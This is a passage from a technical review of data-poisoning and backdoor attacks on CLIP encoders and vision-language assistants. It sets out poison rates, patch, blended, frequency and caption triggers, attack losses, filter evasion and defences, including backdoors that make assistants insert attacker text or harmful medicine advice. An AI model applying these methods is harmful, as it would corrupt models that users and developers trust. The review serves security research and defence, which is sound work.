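The poison rates are low, but the attacker still supplied much of the sheep data. PASCAL, the labelled part of the first dataset, has 50 images per class with five captions each, and half of them went into training. That makes 125 correct sheep captions, the same number as the poisoned pairs. The Flickr photos may add some more, but the attacker was still competing with few correct sheep pairs. When the researchers tried every combination of PASCAL's 20 classes, the attack usually worked, except with "person" as the target. Many photos with other labels also show people, so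 the training data contains far more correct pairs about people than the labels suggest.

Yang and colleagues also tested which encoder takes up the poison by repeating the whole-class attack on Flickr-PASCAL with one or both encoders frozen. Over five runs, the highest-ranked aeroplane came at position 2.4 on average when both encoders could change, 2.8 when only the image encoder could, and 3.8 when only the text encoder could. With both frozen, it came at position 84. So either encoder can learn the false association almost as well as the two together, which is the possibility that Carlini and Terzis worried about. Which encoder changes doesn't matter for an attack on search, but it does for an attack on people who use only the image encoder, because a change confined to the text encoder never reaches them.

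It is less clear which encoder moves further in normal training. In five repeated runs, the text embeddings drifted further from those of a clean model (a cosine distance of 0.103) than the image embeddings did (0.094). When the researchers kept only one caption per image, the order reversed, with 0.044 for text and 0.047 for images. These differences are too small for me to conclude that one encoder is the weak point.

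These are dirty-label poisons, and a filter can find them. The researchers used a separate CLIP model to discard every pair whose image and text were too far apart in its embedding space, which cut the aeroplanes' share of top-ten appearances from 93.6% to 1.6%. Fine-tuning the poisoned model on clean captions cut the share to 3.2% within 50 batches. Neither defence was tested against an adaptive attack.

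### Choosing the pair of concepts

An attacker may do better with concepts that are closer in meaning than sheep and aeroplanes. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *MP-Nav* that earlier attacks picked their concepts and examples at random, so correctly labelled data diluted the poison, sometimes enough to make the attack fail. Their tool looks for pairs of concepts with similar meanings, then for the individual examples that should best withstand that dilution. The attacker still only adds examples to the training set. They report that the tool significantly improved two existing attacks, AtoB, which swaps one concept for another, and ShadowCast, which targets vision-language assistants, while the models kept their ordinary performance across several datasets.

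This fits the geometry, since a photo that starts 40° from the wrong captions has less than half as far to turn as one that starts at 90°. A filter that compares images with captions should also be less likely to flag a mismatch between neighbouring concepts. The attacker has to settle for a smaller mistake, but smaller mistakes can still be serious. The plain-language summary of *MP-Nav* gives the example of a model confusing one type of medicine with another.

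### Writing better captions

An attacker can also choose the captions. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (November 2025), Yao, Zhao and colleagues keep the basic attack of pairing one image with many wrong captions, but improve the captions. They found two problems with copying captions from a public collection. First, in a collection of a million pairs, more than half of the ImageNet classes had too few captions for an attack needing 30. Second, a caption describes more than the object. A sentence that mentions a bucket may be mostly about a beach, and then it pulls the target photo towards beaches as well.

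The method removes the words that name the object from each caption, then ranks the captions by how closely the remaining words relate to the wrong class. A text generator writes new captions from the highest-ranked ones, and a filter drops those that repeat each other. The attacker can upload pairs but can't guarantee that the curator will keep them, and knows nothing about the victim's model.

The attacked models were again CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, which the researchers trained from scratch for ten epochs on a million pairs from either Conceptual Captions or YFCC. They chose 24 target images, gave each a random wrong class, and wrote 35 captions for each. The 35 pairs for one image make up 0.0035% of the training set, and the 840 pairs for all 24 make up 0.084%. On Conceptual Captions, the model misread 23 of the 24 images as the attacker intended, compared with 15 for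 Yang and colleagues' earlier method. On YFCC, it misread 22, compared with 16.

This experiment also gives some direct evidence that varied captions matter. The attack succeeded on 18 of 24 images when the text generator used its standard method, which tends to produce near-copies. Using a generation method that favours variety raised this to 20, filtering out repeats alone raised it to 22, and doing both raised it to 23. With so few images, the differences between successive versions could be due to chance, but the overall trend fits the caption-set argument.

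The poison lowered the models' normal accuracy from 33.4% to 32.2% on Conceptual Captions, and from 11.0% to 9.0% on YFCC, a loss of almost a fifth. Even before poisoning, the YFCC model was far less accurate than anything a developer would release.

### A trigger in the text

Yao and colleagues adapted the method into a backdoor whose trigger is a rare word or a short sentence in the user's query. The attacker wants any query containing the trigger to return pictures of boats, regardless of the rest of the query. To plant the backdoor, the attacker pairs photos of boats with captions about other things and adds the trigger to each caption.

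In the single-image attack, the image stays the same while the captions vary, so training moves the image's embedding. In this attack, the captions share only the trigger and the photos all show boats, so the text encoder can best lower the loss by linking the trigger to boats.

For the word trigger, the researchers used 20 boat photos with five captions each, or 100 pairs (0.01%). On Conceptual Captions, a boat photo came first for 92.7% of queries with the word trigger and 98.7% of those with the sentence trigger, compared with 0.4% for a clean model. Simply adding the triggers to random captions gave 72.1% and 64.4%. On YFCC, the figures were lower, at 70.6% for the word trigger and 79.1% for the sentence trigger.

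The researchers also tested published defences. RoCLIP, which changes how training matches images with texts, left 17 of the 24 single-image attacks working on Conceptual Captions, and CleanCLIP, which fine-tunes the trained model on clean data, left 18. SafeCLIP, which separates suspicious pairs from safe ones during training, did much better against the word trigger, cutting its first-place rate from 92.7% to 29.7%. ONION, a filter for triggers in text, caught only about 3% of the pairs with the sentence trigger.

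### Does this hold for larger models?

The models in most of these experiments were small. Carlini and Terzis attacked a model with 29 million parameters, and they trained on at most 15 million pairs because a single YFCC model took about 600 GPU-hours. Yao and colleagues used newer methods but only a million pairs, so their 2025 results don't extend the evidence to larger scales.

Yang and colleagues did attack a larger network, ViT-L/14, which has about 259 million parameters by their count. Their whole-class attack worked about as well on it as on the two smaller image encoders they tested. But OpenAI had already trained that encoder on data that Yang's team hadn't poisoned, and the attack took place during fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand pairs. The result shows that a large pretrained model can learn a false association from a small poisoned dataset, but not that three bad pairs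 would still work in a web-scale training run.

The LAION-400M experiment by Carlini and colleagues is the closest test of whether an attack's success depends on the poison rate or the number of poisoned pairs. Six of ten attacks worked with 1,000 pairs each. If the rate matters, one in a million of LAION-400M would be about 400 pairs, and if the number matters, three to fifteen pairs might be enough. Since 1,000 is above both figures, the experiment doesn't show which one matters.

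The attacks in these experiments were on CLIP, and it is also unclear how far the results carry over to later encoders, many of which use the sigmoid loss. Training can lower that loss too by moving either the image or the text embedding, so the caption-set argument should apply, but none of the experiments tested whether it does.

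## How does a small patch become a backdoor in CLIP?

An attacker can control how CLIP classifies any photo, rather than just one, by pasting the same small patch onto many different training images and pairing them with captions about one class. Carlini and Terzis tested this in 2021 with a checkerboard square. If the class is "banana", one poisoned pair might be a patched bus with a caption about a fruit stall, and another a patched dog with a caption about a banana split. After training, the attacker pastes the patch onto a new picture, and the model should label it a banana.

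### Why the patch comes to mean the class

When training reaches the patched bus, moving the photo's embedding towards the banana caption lowers the loss. The image encoder could do this by linking buses with bananas, but the training set also contains many ordinary bus photos with captions about buses, and those pairs mostly undo the link. The same happens with the dog. No clean image contains the patch, so every poisoned pair strengthens the link between the patch and bananas. As in the single-photo attack, varied captions make the poisoned pairs less likely to change the text encoder instead of the image encoder.

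The poisoned pairs don't need to appear in the same batch. With 300 of them among 3 million and batches of 1,024, only about one batch in ten contains a poisoned pair. CLIP's loss also never compares two images with each other. Patched images end up close together because training moves each one separately towards captions about bananas.

Carlini and Terzis found that two randomly chosen ordinary images had an average similarity of about 0.1 in their model, while two images with the patch had 0.78, whatever the pictures showed. A simplified calculation can roughly estimate the size of the patch's effect. Suppose the patch adds the same component, of length w, to every image's embedding, at right angles to the ordinary embedding, which has length 1. Two patched images then have a similarity of (0.1 + w²)/(1 + w²). If w is 1, so that the patch counts as much as the rest of the picture, the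 similarity is 0.55. It reaches 0.78 only when w is about 1.76.

*CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi et al., 2023) compared 500 ImageNet photos with copies that carried a trigger. The similarity between a photo and its copy was 0.8 in a clean model but 0.19 in a poisoned one (converted from the reported distances), so the poisoned model's representation of the copy reflected little of what the photo showed.

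*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compares two classifiers built on CLIP, one fine-tuned on clean images and the other on images with a patch backdoor. It uses a tool that describes in words what each of CLIP's attention heads responds to. Adding the patch to an input left these descriptions largely the same in the clean classifier but changed them a great deal in the backdoored one. The fine-tuning used labelled images instead of captions, so this is only indirect evidence about poisoned web data.

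### How many images, where and how big?

Carlini and Terzis again used Conceptual Captions and a ResNet-50 image encoder. They trained 32 models at each of three poison rates, up to 0.05% (1,500 images), which took about 10,000 GPU-hours. With 300 patched images (0.01%), zero-shot classification gave the attacker's label about 50% of the time.

Later experiments had much higher success rates with as many images or fewer. Bansal and colleagues reached 95.3% with 75 patched images, 98.1% with 300 and 99.9% with 1,500, on the same dataset and type of encoder. Captions probably explain part of the gap. Carlini and Terzis used only captions from the training set for their backdoor. Bansal and colleagues used sentences such as "a photo of a banana", which nearly match the text a zero-shot classifier compares images with. They also trained for 64 epochs instead of 30. Since CLIP's standard templates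 are public, the higher figures are a fair estimate for a victim who uses them, and the 50% is closer to what an attacker can expect if the victim doesn't.

Training 32 models for every variation would have cost too much, so Carlini and Terzis introduced a cheaper measure, the backdoor z-score. It shows how unusually similar two images become when both carry the patch:

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{Mean}\left[\langle f(u\oplus b),f(v\oplus b)\rangle\right]-\operatorname{Mean}\left[\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle\right]}{\operatorname{Var}\left[\langle f(u),f(v)\rangle\right]}$$

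Here f is the image encoder, u and v are random images, and u ⊕ b is image u with the patch b on it. The printed formula divides by the variance, but the text describes the gap between 0.78 and 0.1 as five standard deviations. If that gap of 0.68 is five standard deviations, the standard deviation is 0.136 and the variance is 0.0185, so dividing by the variance would give a z-score of about 37. The reported scores are all below 6, so the divisor was almost certainly the standard deviation.

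The z-score needs only eight models per setting because it varies less from run to run. It measures whether patched images cluster together in embedding space, not whether they are near the captions for the target class, banana. Carlini and Terzis justify it by showing that the more similar two images are, the more likely they are to get the same label.

The best position for the patch depended on the number of poisoned images. With 75 images, a patch that always sat in the upper left corner gave a z-score of 2.5, while a patch in random positions gave almost zero. The researchers had expected random placement to do worse, because the model has to recognise the patch anywhere in the picture. They were surprised that random placement became far more effective above 300 images. It also made the attack work equally well wherever the patch appeared at test time, whereas the corner version weakened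 if the patch moved. Someone who wants to put a sticker on a real object can't control where it will appear in a photo, so they probably need the larger number of poisoned images.

In 224 × 224 pixel images, a 2 × 2 patch failed to create a backdoor, but a 4 × 4 patch, about 0.03% of the picture, worked with 75 poisoned images. The backdoor grew stronger with patch size up to 16 × 16, or 0.5% of the picture. Larger patches brought no clear gain, and 32 × 32 may have been slightly worse.

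### Other kinds of trigger

A checkerboard square is easy to spot, so researchers have tried less obvious triggers. A blended trigger mixes a faint second image or noise pattern into the whole picture. A warping trigger slightly distorts the picture but adds nothing to it. A clean-label trigger (Bansal and colleagues call it "label-consistent") is an ordinary patch that the attacker adds only to images whose captions already mention the target class, without changing the captions.

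Bansal and colleagues used 1,500 poisoned images (0.05%) for each kind. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, did a rough search for the lowest poison rate that worked well for each trigger. They also tested a second type of image encoder, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Many links in Conceptual Captions no longer worked, so they had only 2.3 million pairs, 0.1% of which is about 2,300 images. All these attacks targeted the label "banana".

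| Trigger | What a person could notice | Success, Bansal and colleagues (ResNet-50, 0.05%) | Success, Huang and colleagues (ResNet-50) | Success, Huang and colleagues (ViT-B/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | The square and the false caption | 99.9% | 100% at 0.01% | 99.8% at 0.1% |
| Blended image | Faint haze or grain, and the false caption | 99.5% | 75.9% at 0.1% | 95.8% at 0.1% |
| Warping | Little in the image, but the false caption | 99.2% | 83.8% at 0.1% | 12.2% at 0.1% |
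| Clean-label patch | The square, with a true caption | 83.6% | 95.0% at 0.07% | 19.0% at 0.07% |

On the ResNet-50, the visible patch needed the fewest poisoned images, about 230, compared with roughly 1,600 for the clean-label version and 2,300 for the others. An attacker can also print a patch and stick it on an object. Blending and warping change the whole picture, so the attacker has to edit the image file before the model receives it.

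Hiding the trigger in the pixels only partly hides the attack. Bansal and colleagues class the blended trigger as invisible, but their version can shift a pixel by up to 51 of its 255 brightness levels, and a careful viewer would probably see grain. The captions are a bigger problem for the attacker because, in every row except the last, a picture of something else has a caption about bananas, and anyone who compares the two can see the mismatch.

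The clean-label attack avoids the false caption, but training pushes the encoder less strongly to learn the patch. A photo of a banana already matches a caption about bananas, so the model can fit the pair without using the patch. The attacker also needs enough pictures of the target class, which are easy to find for bananas and harder to find for rare classes.

Attacks often succeeded at different rates on the two encoders Huang and colleagues tested, and it is hard to say why. Warping worked on the ResNet-50 and mostly failed on the transformer, as did the clean-label patch, while the blended trigger did better on the transformer. A photo filter used as a trigger succeeded 79% of the time on the ResNet-50 and 41% on the transformer, and a faint stripe pattern succeeded 67% and 83% of the time, respectively. All the models in this comparison were weak, with ordinary accuracy of 17% or less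 on ImageNet, so the results may not hold for transformers trained on hundreds of millions of pairs.

Attackers can also optimise the trigger against a copy of the model, as in BadCLIP and BadCLIP++, which are designed to survive attempts to repair the model.

### A backdoor that nobody planted

Ordinary web data may produce the same effect by accident. When Huang and colleagues ranked the images in Conceptual Captions by how unusual their embeddings were, they found a group of similar pictures that all had the same caption about a birthday cake with number candles. The group made up 798 pairs, about 0.03% of the dataset, a higher rate than most deliberate patch attacks need.

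To test whether the models had learned a backdoor, the researchers searched for a small pattern that would move any image's embedding towards the cake caption. They tested their own CLIP model and one that OpenCLIP had trained on Conceptual 12M and released. They report that the search recovered the cake picture's pattern from both. Pasted onto ImageNet photos, the recovered patterns made the two models choose the cake caption 92% and 99% of the time. The resemblance between the recovered patterns and the repeated picture is better evidence of a backdoor than these rates, because an optimised patch can fool a clean model too.

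### What a classifier inherits

A linear classifier trained on a frozen, backdoored encoder may not respond to the trigger, even though the encoder still has the backdoor. Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor could work in the zero-shot classifier but not in a linear probe on the same encoder. In their targeted attack on a single photo, however, the two classifiers failed together. Carlini and Terzis don't explain the difference.

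Bansal and colleagues' measurements suggest why the backdoor may not work on a linear probe. In their poisoned model, ordinary banana photos stayed among the other ordinary photos. Their similarity to images with the trigger was only about 0.25, barely more than the 0.19 between those images and their own clean originals. The trigger had moved images towards captions about bananas, which lie in a different part of the embedding space from banana photos. A zero-shot classifier compares an image with captions, so the trigger makes it answer "banana". A linear probe learns from clean photos where banana photos lie, and may put the triggered images in some other class. The user would probably still get a wrong answer, but the attacker would no longer choose it.

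A strong enough attack does seem to affect a linear probe. Bansal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on clean ImageNet data, using an encoder poisoned with 1,500 patched images. This classifier gave the attacker's label to 89.8% of patched test images, compared with 99.9% for the zero-shot classifier. Fine-tuning the whole encoder on 50 clean labelled images per class cut the rate to almost zero. The backdoor is therefore most dangerous to developers who leave the encoder frozen.

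An attacker who controls training can target this kind of reuse directly. *BadEncoder* (2021) fine-tunes a released encoder with a loss the attacker chooses. It reports high success against CLIP, both in zero-shot classification and in classifiers trained on CLIP's embeddings.

Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Native Success*, located the backdoor by swapping encoders between poisoned and clean models. They reproduced five published attacks on CLIP, including Carlini and Terzis's, in a model that started from OpenAI's weights, and tested them on a simple ten-class dataset. With Carlini and Terzis's attack, a poisoned image encoder paired with a clean text encoder gave the attacker's label to 99.99% of triggered images. A clean image encoder paired with the poisoned text encoder did so for 9.9%, about what chance would give. Classifiers built on the frozen image features were almost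 fully vulnerable, but the same model scored only 0.0001 on an image-text retrieval test. A high attack success rate in classification therefore doesn't show that a search engine using the same encoder is at similar risk.

The text encoder can also carry a backdoor, but poisoned captions didn't reliably create one. Even after Xiang and colleagues tried to strengthen Yao and colleagues' caption attack, putting its trigger in a search query failed to bring up the attacker's target. Their copy had a top-five success rate of 21.5% at best even at the attack's original goal, so they may not have reproduced it at full strength. When they instead fine-tuned the text encoder directly, as an attacker who controls training could, the trigger hijacked 99.1% of queries and left systems that use only the image encoder nearly unaffected.

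### What an assistant inherits

An assistant with a frozen encoder can also inherit the encoder's backdoor. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) fine-tuned the CLIP encoder used in LLaVA-1.5 so that any image with the trigger would produce nearly the same features as one chosen picture, a cat lying on a carpet. The trigger was faint, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. They needed 5,000 images and no access to the assistant.

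LLaVA, built on this encoder, described the cat in response to practically every triggered image across five sets of test pictures. It could also fluently answer further questions about a scene that wasn't there, unlike a model with a backdoor that produces one fixed sentence. LLaVA's scores on ordinary images fell by 1.4 points on average. Because the backdoor was entirely in the encoder, it also worked in a larger version of LLaVA without further training by the attacker.

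Liu and Zhang assume an attacker who controls training, so their results don't carry over to poisoned web pages. They also tried Carlini and Terzis's data-only attack on two smaller CLIP encoders and measured how similar triggered images became to the chosen picture. Average similarity rose from 0.120 to 0.126 on one encoder and from 0.232 to 0.265 on the other. They conclude that poisoned captions can't steer an encoder precisely enough, partly because CLIP's short final embedding drops much of an image's detail, while an assistant uses a much longer set of features from inside the encoder.

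That test is hard for the attack to pass, however, because poisoned captions teach the encoder to link a patch with a word, and nothing in them would bring patched images close to one particular photo. A low similarity to the cat picture therefore doesn't show whether an assistant would call a patched bus a banana. Even an attacker who controls training can't be sure that a backdoor designed for classifiers will work in an assistant. When Liu and Zhang put an encoder attacked with *BadEncoder*'s method into LLaVA, the assistant described the target picture only 2.2% of the time on average, and its answers about ordinary images collapsed. The same method succeeded about 99% of the time in MiniGPT-4, which is built on a different encoder.

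## How do image triggers take control of what a vision-language assistant says?

An attacker can backdoor a vision-language assistant through its image encoder, as Liu and Zhang did with the cat picture, or while fine-tuning the assistant to describe images and answer questions. Fine-tuning gives the attacker more choice, because the output is free text instead of a label. Suppose a user uploads a photo of a red bus, and the photo contains the trigger. The attacker may want the assistant to describe the bus correctly and add a web address, to call the bus green, or to describe a different scene altogether. Other triggers make the assistant answer requests it would normally refuse, or take harmful actions.

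Users will get suspicious if the answer is nonsense apart from the attacker's text, so researchers report both how often that text appears and how good the rest of the answer is. To measure quality, they usually delete the attacker's text and compare what remains with captions that people wrote. One common score is CIDEr, which rises as a caption shares more of its distinctive wording with the human ones.

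### Inserting a phrase into a caption

Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) attacked BLIP-2 in *TrojVLM*. BLIP-2 is an assistant that connects an image encoder to a language model through a small adapter, and they trained only the adapter. In each poisoned example, they put a 20 × 20 pixel patch on the image and inserted a fixed word, sentence or web address at a random point in the caption.

The ordinary word-prediction loss handles such captions badly. The model has to produce a phrase unrelated to the words before it, then carry on with the description. When the researchers used only this loss, the model sometimes wrote nonsense or repeated the phrase. They therefore added a second loss that compares meanings:

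$$L_{SP}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos(\bar e_i,e_i)$$

Here e_i is the embedding of word i in the reference caption, ē_i is the embedding the model predicts, and N is the number of words. The researchers average this loss separately over the clean and poisoned examples, then add both averages to the word-prediction loss. Suppose the correct word is "dog" and two versions of the model both give it a probability of 0.6, so the word-prediction loss is 0.51 for each. If the second most likely word is "puppy" for one version and "spoon" for the other, the embedding loss should be lower for the "puppy" version because its prediction is closer to "dog".

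The attacker's text appeared in 97.5% to 99.7% of the backdoored BLIP-2's answers to triggered images, across three captioning datasets and two question-answering datasets. On ordinary images, the model's captions were no worse than the unpoisoned model's, and its question-answering score fell by at most 1.6 points, from 45.0 to 43.4.

The second loss had little effect on the attack's success rate. On the Flickr8k captioning dataset, the attack succeeded 97.6% to 98.8% of the time with the loss and 96.1% to 97.9% without it. The loss also raised CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, by 2 to 6 points on triggered images.

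Caption quality fell slightly when 5% of the examples were poisoned but was normal at 10% or more. In a dataset the size of Flickr8k, 10% would be about 800 images. In August 2026, *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* reported 97.6% success on a later model for a version of TrojVLM extended to several phrases.

### Planting the phrase without the original data

In TrojVLM, the attacker has the model's training data. Someone who downloads a finished model usually doesn't, and fine-tuning it on other data can damage its normal behaviour. Lyu, Yao and colleagues designed an attack called VLOOD for this situation in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024). They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 image-text pairs from a different dataset, plus copies of those pairs with the trigger and the target phrase added.

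With the word-prediction loss alone, the phrase appeared in 99.9% of captions for triggered images but also in 62.7% of captions for ordinary ones, so anyone trying the model would notice. VLOOD combines three remedies:

$$L=(1-\lambda)\left(L_{\text{clean}}+L_{CKP}\right)+\lambda\left(L_{\text{poison}}+L_{CCP}\right)$$

L_clean and L_poison are the word-prediction losses on the clean and poisoned halves of the data. L_CKP compares the backdoored model with the original on clean images and grows as their word probabilities diverge. L_CCP is similar to TrojVLM's second loss but applies only to triggered images, where it measures the distance between predicted and reference word embeddings. The weight λ changes during training, rising when the model does better on clean data than on poisoned data so that the poisoned half counts for more.

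Each remedy failed when the researchers added it alone to the word-prediction loss. L_CKP erased the backdoor completely. L_CCP kept the backdoor, but the phrase also appeared in 85.2% of ordinary captions. The changing weight kept the phrase out of ordinary captions but lowered the CIDEr score on ordinary images to 104.0, from 113.5 for the unpoisoned model. With all three remedies together, the phrase appeared in 99.9% of triggered captions and no ordinary ones, and the CIDEr score on ordinary images was 115.0.

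The backdoor hurt question answering more, lowering BLIP-2's score from 45.0 to 39.4 on one dataset and from 66.1 to 60.9 on the other. A developer who compared it with the original model might well notice the drop. Using more poisoned samples didn't help. The attack already succeeded 99.9% of the time with 1,000 samples instead of 3,000, while 5,000 lowered the quality of ordinary captions.

### Changing a single word

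A backdoor that makes the model output a fixed phrase is easy to spot when the phrase appears with unrelated images. *BadToken* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead alters the answer the model would have given. In its substitution attack, the trigger makes the model replace one chosen word with another, such as "red" with "green", and answers that don't contain the chosen word stay the same. In its addition attack, the model gives its normal answer and then adds text chosen by the attacker, such as a recommendation for a harmful medicine.

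The model must learn that the trigger matters only when the word "red" would appear. The researchers therefore build two image sets of equal size, one with descriptions that contain "red" and one drawn at random. They add the trigger to both, but change the answers only in the first. Without the second set, the model might learn to write "green" whenever it detects the trigger. By definition, the rule applies to the word "red" whatever it describes, so a red car in the same scene would be called green along with the traffic light.

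BadToken's total loss has three parts:

$$L=\alpha L_{bd}+(1-\alpha)L_{cl}+\beta L_{emb}$$

L_bd is the word-prediction loss on triggered images, and L_cl is the same loss on clean copies of those images. The attack also trains the image encoder, which could disrupt the encoder's connection to the language model, so L_emb keeps the features of clean images close to those of the original model. Yuan and colleagues tested the attack on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, using a small logo as the trigger and 100 test images per task. They report a high success rate and say the models maintained normal performance. They assume the attacker is a dishonest developer or service provider with full access to the model.

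Other attacks also avoid fixed phrases. TokenSwap makes the model name the right objects but confuse how they relate, for example by swapping who is chasing whom. Shadow-activated backdoors insert the attacker's text, such as an advertising slogan, whenever the answer concerns a chosen object, so they don't need an added pattern.

### Answering a different question

In *Phantasia* (April 2026), Tran and Nguyen showed how easily a filter can remove fixed phrases. They adapted a filter that deletes each word whose removal makes a sentence much less surprising to a language model. An advertisement in the middle of a caption stands out, so it is easy to catch. The filter cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

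Their own attack makes the model answer a question chosen by the attacker instead of the user's. The answer reads naturally and changes with the image. The trigger is faint random noise, like the noise a camera produces in poor light.

Training has two stages. In the first, one copy of the model, the teacher, learns to answer the hidden question about triggered images. In the second, another copy, the student, sees the same images with the user's question and learns to give the hidden question's answer. Besides the word-prediction loss, two loss terms train the student to attend to the same parts of the image as the teacher and to assign similar probabilities to words. Half the training examples are poisoned.

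The hidden question has to suit most images. If the attacker chose "Which sport are the people playing?", the model would keep replying that it saw no sport, and the repetition would expose the backdoor. Tran and Nguyen define a generality score for the question and require it to be at least 0.8. Their printed formula counts images that lack what the question asks about, which would favour the sport question, so they probably meant to count images that contain it.

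In Phantasia's captioning tests, the hidden instruction was to write an advertising slogan for the scene. By the main measure, which compares the output with a reference slogan, the attack succeeded on only 11% to 20% of images across BLIP, BLIP-2 and LLaVA. These figures probably understate its success, because two good slogans for one picture can share few words and, by a second measure, all the outputs followed the hidden instruction. In the question-answering tests, where the hidden question asked for the most prominent colours, success ranged from 43% to 73%.

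Someone who asks how many people are in a photo and gets the answer "blue and white" will notice the error. Phantasia is therefore stealthy mainly against automatic filters, unless the attacker picks a hidden question very close to the real one. For example, Tran and Nguyen suggest that an attacker could make a driving assistant report the second-closest object when asked for the closest.

The teacher also raised the attack's success rate only slightly. With the teacher, the rate was 55.2% on one question-answering dataset and 73.1% on the other. When Tran and Nguyen fine-tuned BLIP directly on clean and poisoned pairs, in the style of *BadNets*, it was 52.9% and 72.7%.

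### One poisoning, many captions

*Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* describes a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the caption after training. To plant it, the attacker pastes a small picture into the corner of a larger one and replaces the caption with a description of the small picture. For example, a photo of a street with a tiny pig in the corner gets a caption about a pig. Other poisoned photos have different small pictures with matching captions, so the model can lower its loss by learning to describe whatever is in the corner. After training, the attacker can paste in a picture that was never in the training data and get a caption about it.

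A pasted picture is easy to see, and even an unpoisoned model sometimes describes it. To hide it, the attacker computes a pattern that a public image encoder represents in nearly the same way:

$$TS(z)=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\lVert\Phi(x\oplus\delta)-\Phi(x\oplus t(z))\rVert_2$$

Here z is the caption the attacker wants, t(z) is a small picture that shows it, and Φ is the encoder. The first term encodes photo x with the faint noise δ in its corner, and the second encodes the same photo with the small picture there. No pixel can change by more than ε. If the attacker has no picture that fits the caption, an image generator can make one. The attacker doesn't need the victim's model, though the method works best when the victim uses an encoder similar to Φ.

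The researchers poisoned part of a fine-tuning set of 3,500 pairs and used the normal training procedure, with the image encoder frozen. They counted an attack as successful if the output's similarity in meaning to the target caption met a threshold of 0.6. All the test captions were new to the model.

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 | Unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small picture, visible | 92.0% | 80.3% | 81.7% | 43.3% |
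| Noise, up to 8 of 255 brightness levels | 69.0% | 60.7% | 64.7% | 0.7% |
| Noise, up to 16 of 255 levels | 86.0% | 77.7% | 82.3% | 1.7% |
| Meaningless-looking patch | 87.7% | 84.3% | 85.7% | 2.0% |

The first three columns show results on Flickr8k. The last column matters most for the visible picture, because an unpoisoned model already described it 43.3% of the time. For the hidden triggers, that baseline rate is almost zero, so they are better evidence that the poison worked. The poisoned LLaVA-1.6 scored 60.5 on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, and the unpoisoned one scored 60.2.

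The multi-phrase version of TrojVLM scored 0% on captions that weren't in its training data. MTAttack, another recent attack, scored 100% on the captions it was trained on and 0% on new ones, though the 0% comes from a single held-out caption. The result isn't surprising, since neither attack teaches the model to read a caption from the trigger.

The poison in the training data is much easier to notice than the triggers. Each poisoned pair has an image with another picture visibly pasted into it and a caption that ignores most of the image, so it is a dirty-label poison. The researchers list hiding the pasted picture during training and keeping the original captions as future work.

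### Triggers that are hard to see

Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan (2026), in *FreqDoor*, hid their trigger in an image's frequencies. A mathematical tool called the Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine texture. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Phase carries most of a picture's outlines, so the attack leaves it alone and changes only some amplitudes:

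$$\tilde A=(1-M)\odot A_c+M\odot\left[(1-\alpha)A_c+\alpha A_s\right]$$

A_c holds the clean image's amplitudes, and A_s holds those of a fixed second image. M selects the frequencies to change, and α controls how much of the second image's amplitudes to mix in. If a selected wave has amplitude 50 in the clean image and 200 in the second, α = 0.1 gives 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 65. Each wave runs across the whole image, so the trigger does too, and a person should notice almost no change.

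The researchers trained only the component that connects the image encoder to the language model, using a loss much like TrojVLM's and a mix of 60% clean and 40% poisoned pairs. On Flickr8k, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with BLIP-2, 99.8% with InstructBLIP and 98.4% with LLaVA. On COCO, a captioning dataset with more varied pictures, the success rates were 89.3%, 83.6% and 54.5%.

Ordinary image processing can weaken the trigger. JPEG compression cut the attack success rate on Flickr8k from 99.6% to 64.0% for BLIP-2, and a slight blur cut LLaVA's from 98.4% to 8.5%. Forwarding a photo through an app that recompresses it may therefore disable the trigger by accident. Three published detectors gave mixed results. One separated triggered from clean images almost perfectly on BLIP-2 but did little better than chance on LLaVA.

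FreqDoor's comparison with earlier attacks is unreliable. Its figures for those attacks match the ones in the VLOOD paper, but its own model scores about 1.75 times as high as the best earlier attack on METEOR, a measure of caption quality. The two sets of scores probably come from different versions of METEOR.

A trigger can also be a mismatch between the image and the accompanying text, such as a photo of a red bus with a user message that mentions a blue one. These semantic-mismatch triggers leave no pattern in the pixels for a detector to find and no rare word in the text. Tran and Nguyen mention a related attack, BadSem, which uses an object's colour as its trigger but still produces a fixed output. That would leave it open to the kind of output filter that caught TrojVLM and VLOOD.

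### What the attacker has to control

The table compares the six attacks described above that have published tests. Changes on ordinary images are relative to an unpoisoned model, in CIDEr points for captions and score points for questions.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Models | Poisoned examples | Success | Change on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM (September 2024) | Control of training | BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP | Caption quality normal from 10% | 95.6–99.7% | Captions −1.2 to +3.4, questions −1.6 to +0.6 |
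| VLOOD (October 2024) | Control of training | BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP | 3,000 (50%) | 97.7–99.9% | Captions −4.8 to +1.5, questions −5.6 and −5.2 |
| BadToken (March 2025) | Control of training | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2 | Each image with and without the trigger (50%) | Reported as high | Reported as small |
| Phantasia (April 2026) | Control of training | BLIP, BLIP-2, LLaVA | 50% | Captions 11–20%, questions 43–73% | No unpoisoned model in the main comparison |
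| Programmable backdoor (August 2026) | Poisoned data only | LLaVA-1.6, Qwen3-VL, MiniGPT-v2 | Part of a 3,500-pair set | 57–89% with hidden triggers | Under 0.3 points on GQA |
| FreqDoor (September 2026) | Control of training | BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, LLaVA | 40% | 54.5–99.8% | No unpoisoned model in the main comparison |

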